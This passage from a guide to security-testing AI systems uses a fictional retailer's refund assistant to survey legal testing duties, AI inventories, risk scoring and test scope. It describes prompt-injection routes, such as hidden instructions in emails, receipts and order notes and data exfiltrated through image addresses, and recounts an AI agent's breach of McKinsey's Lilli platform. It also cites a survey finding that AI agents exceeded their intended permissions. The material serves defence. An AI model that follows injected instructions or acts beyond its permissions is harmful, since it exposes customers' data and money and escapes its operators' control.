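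The case for waiting is weakest for systems that nobody asks about. Suppose the retailer's buying team connects an assistant to its mailbox to summarise suppliers' emails and draft replies. Customers never see it, and the payment company's questionnaire covers only the refund assistant. Yet anyone who knows the address can get text to the model by sending an email, which is how EchoLeak worked. Shoppers know about the refund assistant, but no single shopper can force a test. Requests therefore depend on what outsiders know and how much influence they have, and neither is a good measure of how dangerous a system is.

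Waiting for a request also works badly for systems that change, as the refund assistant did in May and July. The payment company could require a new test after every major change, but the retailer would then be following a contractual rule rather than waiting to be asked.

Someone at the retailer could spend an afternoon comparing the job-advert tool with the mailbox assistant and decide to test only the mailbox assistant. If the retailer waits for a request, nobody has to make that decision, and both systems go untested.

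## What laws, standards, customers and insurers require

No UK or EU law requires every organisation to test the security of its AI systems by attacking them. Existing duties depend on what a system is for, whose data it handles and what the organisation has promised in its contracts. Some require one test before launch, others require a test every year, and a few require a new test after a change.

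### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems such as those used in border control, and requires chatbots to tell people that they aren't talking to a human. The European Commission (2025) explains that all other systems can be sold or used without meeting any requirements. Officials estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems, but that estimate was for a proposal published in 2021, before chatbots built on language models were common.

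The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists several attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a document is an outsider's attempt to alter a system's outputs, so the general rule appears to cover it.

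The duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, as Article 15 doesn't itself prescribe a test. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the wording as amended in July 2026, requires testing before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service. The tests must show that the system meets the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 15.

The provider also has to choose its measures and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, might allow an instruction hidden in a CV to change the ranking in at most one in 500 attempts. Setting this limit beforehand stops the provider from choosing one to fit the results.

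After launch, the provider must keep reviewing the system's risks, but Article 9 sets no interval for repeating the tests. A substantial modification does require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

A company that buys the applicant-ranking tool has lighter duties and doesn't have to run a security test. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how the tool works, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

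A company that builds its own system can't rely on this lighter treatment. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. By that definition the retailer is the provider of the refund assistant, even though another company supplies the model.

It is still unclear what evidence will satisfy a regulator. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only standard published by October 2026 was about quality management. *Article 15*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recorded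 robustness test reports as one way to demonstrate compliance, but no regulator has to accept that reading. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions, so a closer reading of the Act may not settle the question.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

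Most high-risk systems already in use on those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An applicant-ranking tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt for years if its provider did not change the design. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

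### How the AI Act treats the refund assistant

A British retailer comes under the AI Act if it offers its refund assistant to customers in the EU, but the assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk. The closest category in Annex III covers essential services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk systems in this category, such as one that decides who receives unemployment benefit or one that scores a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage.

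A system that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay, is outside the category. The refund assistant does something very similar when a customer reports a broken kettle. The examples don't mention shop refunds, but it would be odd to include them and exclude health insurance claims. The assistant would probably fall within the category if the retailer let it decide which customers could buy on credit.

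The retailer would still have to make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the postponement doesn't cover this duty for systems that interact directly with people. But this disclosure duty doesn't require a security test.

The company that supplies the model may also have a duty to test it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing, but only of the model itself.

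One new rule gives providers of systems outside the high-risk category a reason to test. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited the supply of systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the European Union's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. The rule doesn't require testing, but a provider could hardly demonstrate this without trying to get around its own safeguards. The rule doesn't affect the refund assistant, which produces only text.

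### Personal data

The refund assistant reads customers' names, addresses and orders, so UK data protection law applies to it. Article 32 of the UK GDPR requires organisations to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. It lists measures to use where appropriate, including a process for regularly testing whether the security works. The EU GDPR has the same provision.

This is the closest either jurisdiction comes to a general duty to test, and it is already in force. It applies to a corner shop with a customer database as well as to a bank. But it doesn't specify a method or interval, and an organisation can argue that a particular test wasn't appropriate to its risks. It also doesn't mention AI, so a company that looks only at AI legislation could easily miss it.

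Regulators tend to examine such testing after something has gone wrong. In October 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, fined British Airways £20 million over a breach that affected more than 400,000 customers. The regulator said the airline could have used several measures, including rigorous testing with a simulated cyber-attack. If the refund assistant showed one customer's orders to another, the retailer could expect to be asked about its testing, and the out-of-date March report would be a weak answer.

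### The ETSI standard, the UK code and NIST

In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a standard for AI systems at every level of risk. It builds on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and the two documents have nearly identical wording on testing. The code is voluntary, so "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow it, while "should" marks a recommendation.

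The ETSI standard doesn't create a legal duty either, unless a law or contract refers to it. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no related directive or regulation, so a company can't assume that following the standard meets the requirements of the AI Act.

Both documents divide responsibility between developers, who create or adapt a system, and system operators, who deploy it. The retailer is both, so it must test any system it releases, as part of a security assessment, and must also test before deployment as an operator. Both documents also recommend independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system, but a company can meet every requirement (marked "shall") using its own staff.

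Neither document sets an interval for repeating tests, and the duties that follow a change vary. When the provider retires the model in May, the retailer must re-run evaluations on the replacement. The text doesn't specify which evaluations, so the retailer might repeat a public benchmark without testing whether someone could obtain a fraudulent refund.

When the developers add receipt uploads in July, the retailer has to reconsider the threats to the system, because ETSI requires this whenever a new setting or configuration option introduces a security risk. ETSI only recommends testing the new feature, saying that developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The retailer could therefore record that receipts might carry hidden instructions, launch the feature untested, and still meet the mandatory provisions on changes.

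The standard is stricter about record-keeping. Organisations must keep a full inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them, and must log what users and systems do. An auditor can check these records more easily than the quality of a test. ETSI also has a companion document on assessing conformance. In January, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the UK code would soon change to match the standard.

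Suppliers' own statements can count as evidence for some provisions. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests that a company with a chatbot ask its model provider for assurances about model safety and data handling. It suggests that a small organisation offering an open model get a simple self-assessment checklist from each outside supplier. This is realistic for a small firm, but a supplier can complete the checklist without running any attack tests.

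In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. It recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation, and evaluating their security and resilience and documenting the results. The framework goes further than the ETSI standard on repeat testing, but it lets the organisation choose the interval. A customer can make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

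### Yearly tests in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places a firmer duty on banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial businesses. At least once a year, all but the smallest must test every computer system that supports a critical or important function. Employees can do the testing if they are independent of the people who run the system.

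Under DORA's basic testing duty, a bank must run yearly tests on systems that support critical or important functions, whether or not they contain AI. An AI assistant that can move customers' money is probably covered. The bank chooses suitable methods from a list that includes vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. It could meet the yearly deadline without testing for prompt injection, but it would then have trouble arguing that the test suited the system.

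Financial firms that regulators select, mainly for their importance or risk, must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers study the criminals or states likely to attack that firm and imitate their methods on its live systems. The firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and its repair plans, and receives an attestation that the test met the requirements. Such a test is much stronger evidence than a supplier's checklist because the authority approves its scope.

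DORA doesn't apply to the retailer, which isn't a financial firm. A bank using the same refund assistant to reimburse disputed card payments would be subject to very different rules.

### The payment card precedent

Retailers have faced recurring security tests for two decades because of a private standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The card companies created it, and it applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card details. Card companies and banks enforce it through contracts, so a retailer must accept it to take cards.

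Since its first version in 2004, PCI DSS has required penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change to infrastructure or applications. The current version requires tests from inside and outside the network, and a repeat test to confirm that fixes worked. A qualified employee can do the testing if that person is independent of the team responsible for the system. Small merchants that outsource all card processing can use a shorter self-assessment that leaves out the penetration test.

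The standard made testing a scheduled requirement, where before customers had only occasionally asked about it. The card companies no longer have to ask each merchant for a test, and the merchant's security manager doesn't have to persuade the directors that one is worthwhile. A manager who skips the test risks the company's ability to take cards, which is worth much more than the test costs.

Its effect on breaches is hard to measure because the rule covers nearly every business that takes cards, leaving few others for comparison. Compliance also tends to lapse between assessments. Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, found in its *2020 Payment Security Report* that only 27.9% of organisations were fully compliant at an interim check in 2019.

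Critics object that the rule encourages merchants to buy minimal tests just to get the certificate. The merchant usually chooses and pays the tester, as vendors did in the schemes that Anderson criticised. The American retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and within about three months attackers who got in with a contractor's stolen login had taken some 40 million customers' card details. The case shows that a recent certificate doesn't guarantee security, though it doesn't prove that Target's tests were poor.

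PCI DSS leaves less room for minimal tests because it requires a documented testing method that covers the whole boundary of the card-data environment and its critical systems. If a merchant claims that part of its network is separate, testers must check that it is. An equivalent rule for AI would have to specify which tools, documents and user accounts testers must include.

PCI DSS may not apply to the refund assistant. The retailer can probably keep it out of scope if it sends an order number to the payment company and never handles card details, but it is in scope if it can read card numbers or if someone who controlled it could reach the systems that hold them. Receipt uploads could bring it into scope, because customers might photograph a receipt with their card next to it.

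### Questionnaires and audits

A customer or business partner can ask for more than any law requires, but the answer depends on how the question is worded. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard questionnaire for cloud suppliers, which includes a question about whether they have a process for periodic penetration testing by independent third parties. A supplier can truthfully answer yes if such testers examine its website every year, even if nobody has ever tested the security of its chatbot.

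The payment company would learn more by asking the retailer when independent testers last attacked the refund assistant with its refund tool switched on, and what has changed since, because the retailer couldn't answer with a certificate for something else.

Many customers accept an auditor's report in place of their own questions. A SOC 2 report, common among American technology suppliers, gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way to evaluate controls, but don't require it. The report covers only the system the company describes in it, so a reader has to check whether that system includes the AI assistant.

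ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its use of AI. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The auditor checks whether the organisation has defined how it will verify its AI systems and has followed its own procedures, but does not have to test the systems by attacking them.

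ISO/IEC 42001 audits help with missing ownership, because a retailer preparing for one has to assign responsibilities and keep records. But if the retailer's procedure calls for a test only when a customer asks, it could run no tests and an auditor could still find that it had followed the procedure.

### Insurers

An insurer can ask about AI testing on its application form, and a careless answer can leave the business without cover. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk, including the important facts it knows or ought to know. If it deliberately or recklessly fails to do so, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse every claim. If the business made an honest mistake, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the right information.

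In 2022, for example, Travelers asked an American court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The insurer alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a security control that requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides soon agreed to treat the policy as void.

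Suppose the retailer tells its insurer that it regularly tests all its AI systems, based on one test in March. If a forged receipt leads to a large loss in December, the insurer will have a reason to look at the date of the test report. An insurer's question can therefore encourage testing even if nobody checks the answer at the time, as long as the person filling in the form understands what the answer commits the business to.

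### One-off, recurring and change-triggered duties

The table lists what each source requires and whether it applies to the refund assistant. "Recommended" means an organisation can follow the document without doing the test.

| Source | Before first use | Recurring | After a change | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test against thresholds set in advance | Review of risks, with no interval for tests | New assessment after a substantial modification | Not covered |
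| UK GDPR | No specific test | Regular testing where appropriate | No specific trigger | Covered, because it reads customers' data |
| ETSI standard and UK code | Test | No interval for tests | Evaluations of a new model; full retest recommended after a major update | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended | No fixed trigger | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
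| PCI DSS | No separate launch test | Penetration test every year | Penetration test after a significant change | Covered only if it can reach or affect card data |
| DORA | Depends on the firm and system | Yearly test; threat-led test every three years for selected firms | Depends on the firm's testing programme | Not covered |
| Customer or insurer | Whatever the contract says | Whatever the contract says | Whatever the contract says | Covered by the retailer's own promises |

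If the refund assistant doesn't handle card data, the UK GDPR is the only source in the table that legally requires the retailer, even without a contract, to consider regular testing. It doesn't set a date for the next test or specify whether the new model in May required one. PCI DSS would settle both, but only for a system within its scope.

The payment company could close this gap with one contract clause requiring an independent test of the refund assistant, including its refund function, every year and after any change to its model, tools or document sources. The retailer could also adopt this rule itself, starting with the retest after major updates, which ETSI recommends but does not require.

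## Listing the systems and deciding which to test first

A rule that requires a test after every change only protects systems that the company has listed. Suppose it is September and the retailer still has only its March report. The directors set up a standing programme and put the head of security in charge. The head of security asks managers which AI systems the company uses, and they name five: the refund assistant, the job-advert tool, a program that writes product descriptions, an assistant that reorders stock, and a chatbot that answers staff questions about the handbook. After a month of searching, the company finds seven more.

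*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) surveyed 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations used AI or planned to. Of these, 63% said they couldn't see where AI models were in use and what they exposed, up from 56% a year earlier. Backslash, a security company, sponsored the survey. The figure describes how well practitioners think they can see AI use, so it doesn't show how many systems a typical list leaves out.

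### Where to look

Purchasing records are the easiest place to start. Contracts and invoices show the large purchases, and expense claims show the small subscriptions that teams put on company cards. At the retailer, these records include a meeting transcription service and a slide design service.

Login records show which outside services staff have signed in to with work accounts, and which of those services can read a mailbox or shared drive. The head of security learns from these records that the buying team has connected an assistant to its mailbox. Network logs show connections to known AI services, including a free translation website that staff in several departments use. Neither record covers an employee who uses a chatbot on a personal phone.

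NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) suggests sorting network traffic into four groups by source: people inside the organisation, its ordinary automated processes, its AI tools, and anything outside it. This would make a new AI tool easier to notice among ordinary browsing. The profile is a preliminary draft, and NIST was still working through more than 1,400 comments on it in May (NIST, 2026), so the details may change.

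Model bills and access keys reveal systems that the company built itself. A key is a password that a program uses to reach a model, and every active key should match a system on the list. One of the retailer's keys belongs to a developer who left in the spring, but it still runs up a small charge every night because a program uses it to sort customers' complaints into nine categories.

Some systems produce no bill because they run a free model on the company's own machines. Searching the company's code for the names of common AI libraries can find these systems. At the retailer, this search finds a script that writes captions for product photos.

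The hardest systems to spot are inside products the company already owns. A supplier can add an AI feature in a routine update, with no new invoice or login. According to NIST's draft, this makes it difficult to keep an inventory current, especially for products bought from other companies. To find these features, somebody has to read the release notes, check the administrator's settings and ask suppliers. The retailer's twelfth system is an assistant that appeared in its payroll software in June.

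### Unsanctioned AI use

Nobody had approved the mailbox assistant or the translation website. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and more than half said they did so every week. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, gives a lower figure of 27%, but for a different group, government professionals.

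Security testing hasn't kept up with unsanctioned AI use. Only a third of practitioners in the Pentest-Tools.com survey included such use in their assessments, and about 13% hadn't discussed doing so. One likely reason is that testers need a named target and permission to attack it, so unknown tools have to be found before they can be tested.

Staff often use unapproved tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs, or because the policy is unclear or too strict, according to NCSC advice summarised in CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*. The agency recommends reducing unsanctioned use rather than trying to eliminate it, because organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). In *Spotlight on shadow IT*, the NCSC researcher Simon B (2023)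 had already warned against reprimanding staff, because their colleagues will then hide what they use.

The retailer could therefore give staff a month to report their tools without blame. It can still stop a dangerous tool immediately, as long as it doesn't punish the person who reported it.

The systems found in such an exercise often need a response other than an attack test. Staff have been pasting suppliers' contracts into the translation website, so the retailer urgently needs to know whether the service keeps the text. Attacking the website wouldn't reveal that, and the retailer has no right to attack it. The head of security buys a business version with suitable terms, limits its use to help pages and adds it to the list. The mailbox assistant is more useful and more dangerous, so the head of security lists it with a note to test it early.

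Figures for the damage are harder to interpret. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* cites a report by the security vendor Check Point that lists unauthorised AI use, at 41%, among the types of incident organisations reported. If respondents counted the use itself as an incident, the figure doesn't show that it caused any harm.

### What each entry records

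An entry needs enough detail for someone to decide when to test the system and how urgently. The retailer's entry for the refund assistant might look like this.

| Field | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Model and version | Cloud company's model, current version since May |
| Text it receives | Customers' messages, uploaded receipts, help pages, order records, notes from earlier conversations |
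| Data it can read | Every customer's order records |
| Tools | Refunds of up to £100 without approval |
| Users | Anyone who opens the chat window and logs in |
| Last change | July, receipt uploads |
| Last test | March |

The owner listed for each system should be a named person who can order a test and switch the system off. The entry for the last change has to include the provider's changes, such as a new model version. If the provider won't disclose these, "unknown" is a more useful entry than a blank.

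This entry shows two problems before any testing. The system has changed twice since March, and its account on the order database can read every customer's orders, although it needs only those of the customer in the chat. ETSI requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The entry must therefore record what the account can reach, whatever the developers intended. TechInformed also reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Zenity, in which 53% of organisations had AI agents that exceeded their intended permissions.

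Entries can be much longer. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, by the security writer devansh, gives more than 80 questions to answer before a test, including who controls the documents a system retrieves and whether users can add their own plugins. Answering them all for twelve systems could take weeks, and the first answers would be out of date by the end. The retailer can keep the short form for every system and use the long list only for the one it is about to test.

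### Which parts organisations protect, and who decides

An inventory that names only whole products can leave out the parts that most need attention. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a survey, published in September, of more than 300 security professionals. Respondents reported which AI-related assets their organisations had, and which of these had at least one dedicated control, meaning a safeguard set up specifically for that asset.

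Three assets that make AI agents work were the least likely to have one: the software that connects a model to tools and data, the text that flows through the agent while it runs, and the identity it acts under. In the refund assistant, these are the code that passes on refund requests, the messages and receipts, and the account on the order database. Respondents most often named the text and the agents' identities as their greatest worries, so many of them knew about the gap.

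AI-written code was the most widespread asset. Fewer than half of the organisations with such code had a dedicated control to protect it, and almost nobody named it as their main worry. Zeltser points out that employees outside engineering now generate code too, often outside the process where security tools check it. A search of the developers' code would miss these employees' programs.

An asset without dedicated controls may still be protected. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and an ordinary access rule can stop an agent from reading a database as well as a new product can. The survey also covered safeguards rather than tests.

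The chief information security officer or central security leadership had primary responsibility for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared the responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible. This last group was about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as respondents whose security chief was accountable.

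That comparison supports naming an owner, but only weakly. One in eight of 300 is about 38 people, and organisations that haven't chosen an owner may have less AI to protect. The sample was also self-selected, since Zeltser's *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* invited readers to take the survey and pass it to a colleague. Zeltser and the survey's co-author, Sounil Yu, also promote their own planning grid, set out in *The AI Defense Matrix*. It lists types of AI asset against the stages of defence, and Zeltser suggests giving each relevant cell an owner. The grid is more detailed than a twelve-system retailer needs, but its list of asset types is a useful check for missing fields.

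### Scoring the systems

The head of security can't test twelve systems at once. A simple way to rank them is to score each from 0 to 3 on four questions.

| Score | Who can put text before it? | What data can it read? | What actions can it take? | How much harm would a failure do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the team that uses it | Public information | Reply to its user | Minor inconvenience |
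| 1 | Any member of staff | Ordinary internal documents | Prepare work for a person to approve | A cost one team can absorb |
| 2 | Known outsiders, such as suppliers | Trade secrets, or customers' addresses and orders | Change records in ways staff can reverse | A loss that directors or customers would notice |
| 3 | Anyone | Bank details, health records or passwords | Pay money, send messages or do other things that are hard to reverse | Lasting harm to many people or to the business |

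The scores should reflect what the system can do. Telling the refund assistant not to discuss other customers' orders doesn't lower its score for data, because an attacker will try to get round that instruction. A system's owner may score it low to avoid a test, so somebody else should check the score.

The retailer adds up the four scores. A total of 9 or more puts a system in the top tier, 5 to 8 in the middle and 4 or less at the bottom. The boundaries are judgement calls, and a company with more testers could lower them.

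| System | Text | Data | Actions | Harm | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | Top |
| Mailbox assistant | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Middle by total, moved to top |
| Payroll assistant | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Middle |

The mailbox and payroll assistants have the same total but carry very different risks. Any stranger can email the buying team, while only three payroll clerks can type to the payroll assistant. Adding the scores assumes that a point for sensitive data can make up for a point for exposure. It also counts some dangers twice, since a system that reads bank details will usually score high for harm as well.

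Multiplying the scores creates a different problem, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. The refund assistant would get 36, the mailbox assistant 12 and the payroll assistant 0. The retailer might then never test the payroll assistant, even though a criminal could steal a clerk's login. A total is good enough for ranking the systems roughly if a separate rule identifies the most dangerous combination.

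### When private data has a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes that combination and warns that an attacker can easily steal data from a system that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and if the system follows it, the system reads the private data and sends it out through the external channel. Any system with all three features should go in the top tier, whatever its total.

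It is easy to overlook the ways data can leave a system. Even a system that can't send email can leak information to an attacker through an image, as in the demonstration that Rey described, or through a link that the user clicks. The retailer's mailbox assistant only drafts replies, so it scores 1 for actions. But its summaries display images from the web, and a hidden instruction in an email could make it put a supplier's prices into an image's address. This risk moves the assistant to the top tier.

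The refund assistant also meets the rule. It reads messages and receipts from strangers, its account can read every customer's orders, and its reply could show one customer's address to another. A reply counts as a way out for data whenever the reader has no right to see that data.

A guardrail isn't a reason to test a system later. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. Removing one of the three elements is more dependable. When researchers reported such flaws in well-known products, the vendors usually fixed them by closing the route data could leave by. Willison warns that vendors can't do this for customers who combine tools from different sources, as the buying team did.

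The rule concerns only data theft, so it would miss an assistant that reads no private records but can be talked into paying refunds. Such an assistant has to be identified by its total instead. The rule could also fill the top tier at a company where every employee has an assistant connected to email, documents and the web. That company might list the assistants as one system with one shared configuration, and test that.

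### The retailer's three tiers

The refund assistant and the mailbox assistant make up the retailer's top tier. The refund assistant goes first because it can pay out money and has changed twice since its last test. In the meantime, the head of security can stop the mailbox assistant from displaying outside images, which takes a few minutes.

Four systems are in the middle tier: the payroll assistant, the stock assistant, the complaint sorter and the meeting transcriber. The complaint sorter reads text written by strangers, along with their names and addresses, but it can only output one of nine labels, so it has no practical way to send the data out. The meeting transcriber stays in this tier only while it saves its notes to a private folder. If someone sets it to email notes to everyone invited, including suppliers, it will meet Willison's rule and move up.

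The other six are the job-advert tool, the product-description program, the handbook chatbot, the slide designer, the translation service and the caption script. The job-advert tool scores 3 for text, because anyone can write the public pages it draws on, but 0 for data and 1 for actions. The tiers also determine how many hours of testing each system gets.

### Systems run by a supplier

The retailer can't inspect the payroll assistant's internals because it runs on the supplier's computers. ETSI's standard still requires the retailer to test a supplier's product before deploying it, with the developer's support. The standard also requires due diligence on the supplier, but it only recommends that the supplier share its own test findings. The retailer therefore has to do some of the work itself and require the rest in its contract with the supplier.

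The retailer can normally test its own setup of the product. It could create two fictional employees in the payroll system, give a test account access to only one of them, and use that account to ask the assistant for the other's salary. It could also put a harmless instruction in a fictional employee's notes to see whether the assistant follows it. These checks use the retailer's own accounts and data, but some suppliers restrict even this kind of testing, so the head of security should read the supplier's terms first.

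Other tests need the supplier's written permission, including attacks on its servers, attempts to reach other customers' data, and automated tests heavy enough to slow the service. In the UK, unauthorised access to a computer is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and paying for a subscription doesn't authorise a customer to break in. If the supplier uses another company's model, that company's terms may apply as well. The playbook by devansh advises listing as out of scope any supplier services the organisation doesn't control, so that nobody assumes the testers covered them.

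Where the retailer can't test, it can ask for evidence:

- the date of the last independent test, and whether the assistant was switched on at the time
- what the testers could reach, and which of their findings remain open
- which model the product uses, and how much notice customers get before it changes
- whether customers can switch the assistant off and see logs of what it did

Many organisations don't press this hard. In the SANS survey, 69% carried out AI-specific assessments of third parties, up from 57% a year earlier. Yet 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without auditing them, up from 27%. Bromiley concludes from this level of trust that the assessments must be form-filling exercises. The percentages could also mean that some organisations question their small suppliers closely and trust the large ones.

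If a supplier refuses to answer, the retailer shouldn't record the system as tested, though the refusal doesn't show that the product is insecure. The retailer can switch the assistant off, reduce the data it can read, or accept the risk and record a director's name with that decision.

### Signs that the list is failing

The clearest sign that a seemingly complete list is useless is an entry with no owner, or one whose owner has left the company. If the provider retired a model in May and an entry still names it in September, nobody has been maintaining that entry. If the company's model bills keep rising but the list hasn't grown for six months, new systems are probably going unrecorded.

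The list of systems needs an owner. According to Brilliance Security Magazine's *AI Agent Ownership*, the playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework suggests naming a person or team to maintain the list. Without an owner, a programme may exist mainly in documents rather than in practice. In the SANS survey, 50% of security leaders said they had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Both groups answered the same question, but the leaders were a separate group of just 57 people, so the gap may partly reflect different employers.

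Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, quoted in Bromiley's report, recommends naming an owner, listing the AI tools, writing a one-page policy, briefing the team and reassessing after 90 days. At that review, the head of security could pick three entries and check that each system still works as described. They could then pick three bills for model use or login permissions and look for the matching entries, since checking existing entries can't reveal systems missing from the list.

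## What a test of one system should cover

The refund assistant is first on the retailer's list, and in October the head of security hires an outside team to test it for two weeks. The testers agree beforehand what counts as a pass, then go through the system part by part. A single breach is a fail where code enforces a rule, such as the £100 ceiling. If only the model's behaviour prevents an attack, whether the system passes has to depend on what a successful attempt can achieve.

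### Login, interfaces and databases

The software around a chatbot accepts requests at addresses called endpoints, such as one for sending a message and another for fetching an order. If the developers left the login check off one of these, an attacker can use it directly, without fooling the model.

CodeWall, a startup that sells automated attack testing, ran its AI agent against McKinsey's internal AI platform, Lilli, on 28 February 2026. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to a database. The developers had protected the values in each request against SQL injection but not the field names, so the agent could alter the database query. It then used a second flaw, a missing check on which records a user may see, to read individual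 employees' search histories.

Every step of that route was an ordinary software flaw, and none involved prompt injection. The technical detail comes from CodeWall alone. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability but doesn't describe it; the firm fixed it within hours. Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, read CodeWall's account the same way and told The Stack that these were "classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system".

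Only the possible damage was specific to AI. Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database, and CodeWall says the flaw allowed its agent to write as well as read. An attacker could have changed the advice Lilli gave to thousands of consultants without editing any code.

The two companies also differ on how much the agent saw. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files, while McKinsey's investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else unauthorised had accessed client data. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) points out that CodeWall's post does not distinguish between what the agent could reach, what it opened and what it took. SmarterX reports that a source close to McKinsey told the *Financial Times* that the agent had accessed only the names of the files. A test report on the refund assistant should list these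 three categories separately, because a customer whose address somebody copied is in a different position from one whose address was only reachable.

CodeWall then ran similar exercises against two more consultancies. Its *Research & News* describes login details in a public file at Bain and an endpoint at BCG that ran database commands for anyone. CodeWall is publishing its own successes, so these cases can't show how common such flaws are, but all three began outside the model.

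CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the Lilli flaw for more than two years. ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed it. So the retailer's testers shouldn't rely on a scanner to find everything. They get a full list of endpoints from the developers and call each one first without a login and then with the wrong customer's login. They also put unexpected content in field names as well as values, and check which accounts can edit the standing instructions.

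The system passes this part of the test if every endpoint that handles private data refuses both kinds of request, error messages reveal nothing about the database, and the account that serves customers cannot change the standing instructions.

### Instructions in messages, receipts and records

For prompt injection, the testers start by listing every place where an outsider's text reaches the model. The chat window and uploaded receipts are obvious, but the delivery note in each order record, which the customer typed at the checkout, is easier to miss. The testers put a harmless instruction in each place, such as a request to use an unusual word in the reply, to find out which sources the model follows instructions from. They then check what those instructions could make the system do.

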